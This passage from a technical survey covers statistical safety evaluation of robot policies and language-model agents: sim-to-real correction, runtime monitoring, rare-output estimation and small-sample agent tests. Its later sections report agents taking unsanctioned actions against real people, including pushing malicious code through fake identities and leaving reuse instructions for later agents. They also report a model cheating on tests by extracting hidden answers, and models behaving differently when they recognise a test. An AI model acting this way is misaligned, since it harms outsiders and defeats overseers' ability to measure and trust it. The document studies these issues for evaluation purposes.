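The team's main method pools all the simulated scores in a single calculation. It narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which would otherwise have taken many more real trials. They also tested π0, a general-purpose robot policy, after fine-tuning it on seven objects:

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
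|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, 5 positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, 4 positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, 3 easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The simulator helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. In the last row, π0 almost always succeeded in reality, and the simulator could not predict the few exceptions. This is a problem for safety testing, where a good policy also rarely fails.

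More simulation can't make up for a shortage of real trials. With 60 paired trials of π0, the interval barely narrowed after about 5,000 simulations. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) say in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that existing correction methods in general have this limitation. They propose weighting each real trial by how strongly simulators predict its outcome, which they say can work even when the simulators don't closely match reality.

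Badithela and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the real and the additional simulated objects come from the same distribution, but in their experiments the additional objects came from a separate online collection. For π0 in four positions, the simulated average was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the additional ones. If the additional objects were harder, the method underestimates how well π0 handles the real ones.

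Chance in the environment makes the correction much less useful. If the evaluator pairs real and simulated runs of the cart, the slides happen in different steps, so the outcomes are uncorrelated. With real slides in 2% of steps and simulated slides in 1%, the variance of the differences is 0.073, compared with 0.056 for the real outcomes alone, so adding the simulator makes the estimate worse. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seeds and averaging 20 simulations for each real starting position. For the cart, averaging would keep the simulator from making the estimate worse but wouldn't improve it, because every start has the same failure probability. The method is worth using only if the situation, rather than chance, largely determines whether a run fails.

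*X4Val* (2026) removes the need for pairs by training a network on a few real results and plenty of data from other sources, such as simulators or earlier versions of the policy. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with confidence sequences for a robot's real average performance.

### Judging recorded behaviour

A safety requirement may depend on the order and duration of events. In *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), a regulator writes such requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for rules about measurements over time. One rule is that a robot within 0.5 metres of an obstacle must move away within 50 time steps. The regulator needs only recorded runs to check the rules, so it can apply the same ones in simulation and after deployment.

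Each run gets a robustness value for each rule, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For a speed limit, this is the smallest margin below the limit. The regulator looks at the overall robustness, the worst violation and the average violation, then tells the developer which behaviour to improve. Sakano and colleagues tried this on a policy for the video game Mario Kart and on a TurtleBot3 robot, with 100 runs before and after retraining:

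| Rule | Runs that satisfied it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Kart: no acceleration in sharp turns | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8%, apparently because they counted the gain for sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27. Even the best result, one violation in 100 runs, is a modest guarantee, because the true violation rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. In the run with the violation, the kart left the track as badly as it ever had before retraining.

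The kart's runs were all on the same track under the same conditions, so they differ only through the policy's randomness. Sakano and colleagues say that ROVER doesn't address coverage or rare events. They also drove the real robot at half speed in a smaller area. It turned more often than in the simulator, though its path was smoother after retraining than before. They claim a 27% improvement for the real robot, but the gain in the simulator was also 27%. They describe the real runs only by the paths the robot took.

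### Different kinds of randomness

A policy that works under one kind of randomness may fail under another. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) separate five kinds and build them into four Atari games. The game may replace the policy's action with a random one, add random events, or change its rules over time. The policy may also have to work out the state from screen images, as in the standard games, or act with part of the information missing.

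They tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two algorithms that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond, and use it to train a policy. Each algorithm trained for 100,000 steps with three random seeds. The table shows average scores over 100 episodes:

| Version of the game | Breakout, DreamerV3 | Breakout, STORM | Boxing, DreamerV3 | Boxing, STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.7 | 24.2 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
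| 30% of actions replaced | 8.7 | 9.2 | 39.3 | 29.5 |
| Random events | 13.8 | 16.4 | 43.0 | 54.7 |
| Change after 300 steps | 14.9 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 22.4 |
| Half the screen hidden 75% of the time | 3.6 | 6.5 | 61.7 | 45.4 |

Every policy was tested in the same version of the game it trained in, so these scores don't measure how a policy performs under an unfamiliar kind of randomness. They do show that the ranking of two algorithms can reverse from one version to another. In the standard version of BankHeist, a game about robbing banks, STORM scored 1,016 and DreamerV3 scored 562. In a version that hid the city blocks 75% of the time, STORM scored 43 and DreamerV3 scored 850. DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the city gates, where it avoided most of the difficulty, so its high score isn't evidence that it handles missing information well.

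STORI comes closest to testing transfer in the versions that change partway through. After the change in BankHeist, the prediction error of DreamerV3's world model was about seven times as high as before, and that of STORM's about five times, even though both had trained with such changes.

In another experiment, the team repeated one action for 1,000 steps in BankHeist, with and without random events that move the player to another city. The events raised the variance of the real states by about 300, but raised the variance predicted by the learned models by less than 0.02. A policy tested inside such a model would hardly ever encounter the random events, so its measured failure probability could be far too low.

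### Monitoring after release

Some changes should cancel a certificate without any statistical test, such as an updated policy, a replaced sensor or a floor outside the declared range. The same applies to any event that has zero probability under the model, such as a cart sliding two units in one step. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats such an event as an immediate alarm. For all other observations, it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm while the real system still fits the model.

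A failure rate above the promised one takes longer to detect. The sequential test for accepting a policy compared two fixed failure probabilities, but after release nobody knows how bad the real one might be. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) therefore compares the promised rate $p_0$ with many higher rates at once. For a planned $H$ runs, it spaces $H$ rates $r_j$ evenly between $p_0$ and 1. After $t$ runs with $K_t$ failures, the statistic is

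$$M_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. While the true failure rate is at most $p_0$, the expected next value of $M_t$ is never above its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$, however often the customer checks. The runs don't have to be independent, as long as each run's failure probability, given the earlier runs, is at most $p_0$.

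Suppose the vendor promised that the cart would fail in at most 2% of runs, and the customer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If 6% of runs fail, the mixture test raises an alarm after about 230 runs, 14 of which end at the wall. A test that compares 2% only with 6% would need about 130 runs on average, but it might never raise an alarm if the true rate were 2.5%, whereas the mixture test would raise one after about 15,000 runs. The customer should use the promised limit as $p_0$, not the rate observed in the tests, because a cart that fails slightly more often than it did in the tests may still be within the limit.

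To find out that the floor is too slippery before many collisions happen, the customer could monitor slides and compare the assumed rate of 1% per step with 2%. If the real rate is 2%, this test raises an alarm after about 830 steps on average, or 42 runs, during which the cart hits the wall two or three times.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also looks for warnings before failure, by monitoring the value of a certificate function. The evidence against the certificate grows whenever this value rises. The permitted false-alarm probability applies to each run separately, so a customer who sets it to 5% could see up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 runs even if the certificate is still valid.

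## Language-model agents as the policy under test

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model. Each time, it sends the model a text containing the task and everything that has happened so far. The model returns an action, such as a command or a web search, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model is the policy, and the text is its observation. The environment is everything the actions can reach, which may include a company's software, other people and the open internet.

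*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, similarly defines an agent's state by its task, memory and history of tool calls. The policy is usually stochastic, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one. The evaluator can often access the model only through the vendor's interface.

A language-model agent interacting with its environment is formally an MDP, but the text grows at every step, so the same state almost never occurs twice. An evaluator therefore has to group texts before counting transitions. The survey describes a tool, ProbGuard, that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses statistical bounds to issue warnings. As with the cart, such bounds don't reveal whether a group mixes safe and dangerous situations. Abstraction and certificate functions need a formal model of the environment,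 and nobody has one for a software maintainer who reads the agent's messages.

Counting failures in complete runs carries over best to language-model agents because it requires neither the weights nor a model. It still requires independent runs, a fixed policy, a definition of failure, and test conditions that resemble real use.

### Exact checking in a small world

Querying every reachable state also works for a language model if the task has few states and each prompt describes only the current one. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* with small open models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their tool turns each state into a prompt and each answer into an action, then builds and checks the Markov chain as for any other policy. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer.

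One task was Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The table compares four of the language models with a policy trained by reinforcement learning:

| Policy | Probability of falling into the water | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 4.2 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
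| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |

Mistral's perfect score is misleading because Mistral stayed safe by never going towards the goal. A policy that always orders "up" stays in the top row, which has four cells and ten possible transitions. The tool reported exactly these numbers for Mistral, and no other policy that avoids the water stays within four cells.

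These models were small even in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The paper was meant to show that the method works. The method is slow mainly because the model takes time to answer. In a simulated stock market with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the tool reached the five-hour limit before it finished building the chain.

The result applies to the model together with its prompt, the program that interprets its answers, and the seed. A product that samples a new answer each time is a different, stochastic policy. The exact method for stochastic policies needs the probability of each action, and the software that Gross and colleagues used to run the models didn't provide token probabilities. Even with token probabilities, a model that reasons before answering would be a problem, because the probability of an action is then a sum over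 every possible chain of reasoning. The method also excludes policies with memory. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a history of 100 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible values.

### Rare outputs and what it takes to estimate them

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a random input makes a model produce a particular token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings or English words in random order. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model. With that many calls, plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

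Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs, using gradients to find tokens that make the target more likely. One treats each input position separately, while the other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

The other two methods extrapolate from values inside the network or from its output scores. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the last internal values of each run into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This gives $n^2$ artificial runs from $n$ real ones, and the method reports the share that would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

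Both importance samplers beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The position-by-position sampler did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones. The simpler extrapolation, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than always guessing the same number. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton rescaled the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. An evaluator wouldn't know those probabilities, so the methods would probably do worse in practice.

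Importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. No feasible search finds an input that produces a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. This is one reason they still consider extrapolation promising. However, a customer with only a remote interface cannot use three of the four methods, because they need the network's internals, and the fourth barely beat guessing.

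Later work estimates the probability of a whole harmful answer rather than a single token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts a model's internal values to create an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and reweights them. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ for a given query, whereas the same number of plain samples would miss the behaviour 95% of the time. This method also needs access to the model's internals.

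The same approach could in principle work for a whole agent run, because the environment's unknown probabilities cancel from the importance weight if the evaluator alters only the model. But the weight would have one factor for every token the agent writes, and even for the cart, 200 factors were enough to make a badly chosen importance sampler worse than plain sampling.

### Forecasting from a smaller test

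The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's answers or its token probabilities. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that never produces dangerous instructions in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, which is more informative than a result of "no failure".

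Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$\log(-\log Q(n)) \approx c - k\log n$$

and fit the constants $c$ and $k$ to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-5}$. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 to 11.5, or by a sixth. The formula predicts a further fall of a sixth for every factor of ten, so one query in 100,000 should exceed 0.034%.

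They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and measured each query's probability of eliciting one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must be off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

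In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers might not match what an agent does in a long task.

A behaviour that is unlikely on any one query can still be likely to appear across many. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the probability that it appears at least once is 99.3%. Forecasts are useful because a developer can't test at the scale of real use. But they have no confidence intervals, and they depend on the assumed shape of the tail and on just ten queries. They also assume that deployed queries come from the same distribution as the test queries,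 but a determined attacker would deliberately choose queries that don't.

### What ten runs support

Agent evaluations often have few runs because each run takes a long time. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

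The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the success rate are 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes would split at least this unevenly 37% of the time. The counts for The Last Ones therefore don't establish that the newer version is better, though it may well be, and it also completed a second network that the first never had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, a test needs about 40 runs of each version.

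AISI also reports how many steps each model completed, which uses information from unfinished runs. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model averaged 16. The shaded bands in AISI's charts show the lowest and highest result at each budget. Unlike confidence intervals, these bands tend to widen as the evaluator adds runs. Some models had 10 runs at the full budget and others had 5, so the widths of their bands aren't comparable.

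Agents need repeated runs on each task even when the model is set to always pick the most probable token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 runs from six agents, success rates based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even with that setting. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the possible sources of such variation into the task description, the agent, the environment and the scorer.

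### Pooling different models and tasks

To test a safety requirement, the evaluator counts the runs in which the agent did something forbidden. AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

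AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be:

| Model | Affected runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4–15% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

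The 8% figure pools runs from different models, so it depends on how many runs AISI gave each one. More Mythos 5 runs would have raised it. The tasks also differed, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because some agents with correct instructions did the same. A customer would want separate rates for each model and each kind of task, even though the smaller counts give wider intervals.

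The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single line of activity by one agent. The nine affected runs of Mythos 5 may therefore provide much less evidence than nine independent failures would, and the interval of 10% to 36% is too narrow. AISI also stopped all the runs after discovering the behaviour, so the number and length of the runs depended partly on a failure.

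### Restoring the state

Multilevel splitting and repeated comparisons require the evaluator to return the environment to an earlier state. This is easier in some ways for a language-model agent than for a robot. If the model's interface keeps no memory of its own, the evaluator can save the text and resend it, and can use a virtual machine to save the state of the software. But neither method restores a public website or makes a person forget a message. The evaluator can replace websites and people with simulations that can be reset, but then has to ask how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

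### A served model can change

A vendor can replace the model behind an interface without telling its customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 interfaces from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, comparing the probabilities the models gave to single tokens. It flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of the interfaces. Nobody outside the companies could confirm them, but one provider replied that it makes changes regularly. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to match the published version exactly.

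*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes to a model using only its output tokens. The method searches for inputs where even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the distribution of outputs, then regularly queries the model with them. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method with the same access. A customer could run this check before relying on an old test result. The check shows only that something has changed, so the customer would still have to repeat the safety test.

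These checks assume that the provider treats their queries like any others. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send them to the original model, while sending all other queries to a cheaper one. Checks whose queries look like ordinary use are harder to detect.

### Deciding whether a run succeeded

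An agent can meet a test's formal criteria in a way that nobody intended. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

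| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

Each of the two intervals covers only the sampling error under its own scoring rule, not the uncertainty about which rule to use. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

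Many evaluators judge the runs with another language model, which adds its own randomness. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated complete runs of two agents three times and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points in their success rates. Judging the same recorded runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, so the judge alone produced about as much variation as repeating the whole procedure.

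A judge that makes the same mistake every time does more harm to a safety bound than one that errs inconsistently, because judging the same run again doesn't reveal the mistake. If the judge misses half of all violations, 299 runs with no reported violation support an upper limit of 2% on the violation rate, rather than the usual 1%. To find out how many violations the judge misses, the evaluator needs people to check a random sample of the runs, including runs the judge called safe.

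### When a model recognises the test

A language model may notice clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a task with an unusually convenient secret. If it then acts differently, even a large number of test runs won't represent its behavior in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the error can go in either direction. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulated action harms nobody.

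Models can tell tests from real use to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separated test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal values of each of the six models it examined. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which leading models classified transcripts as tests or real use better than chance, but worse than a simple human baseline.

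The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* also cites a study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) explains that a model can recognise a test without acting on it, and measures whether it does act by comparing a safety score between matched prompts that look more and less like tests. A small difference is reassuring only if the model took one version for ordinary use.

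Suppose that an agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. An evaluator sees 299 runs without a failure and claims, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1%. Only about 30 of these runs show how the agent behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and 30 runs without a failure support a limit of 9.5%. The transfer bound can't correct for this because it compares runs that begin in the same state. If the opening text reveals the test, no deployed run begins in the same state as a test run.

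A developer with access to real traffic can look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary use, and finds similar rates except in the jailbreak tests. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such mentions isn't evidence that the model mistook the test for real use. Wu and Hilton instead suggest choosing a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible deployment input some small probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. That would require estimating extremely small probabilities for long sequences of actions, and their experiments cover only a single token.
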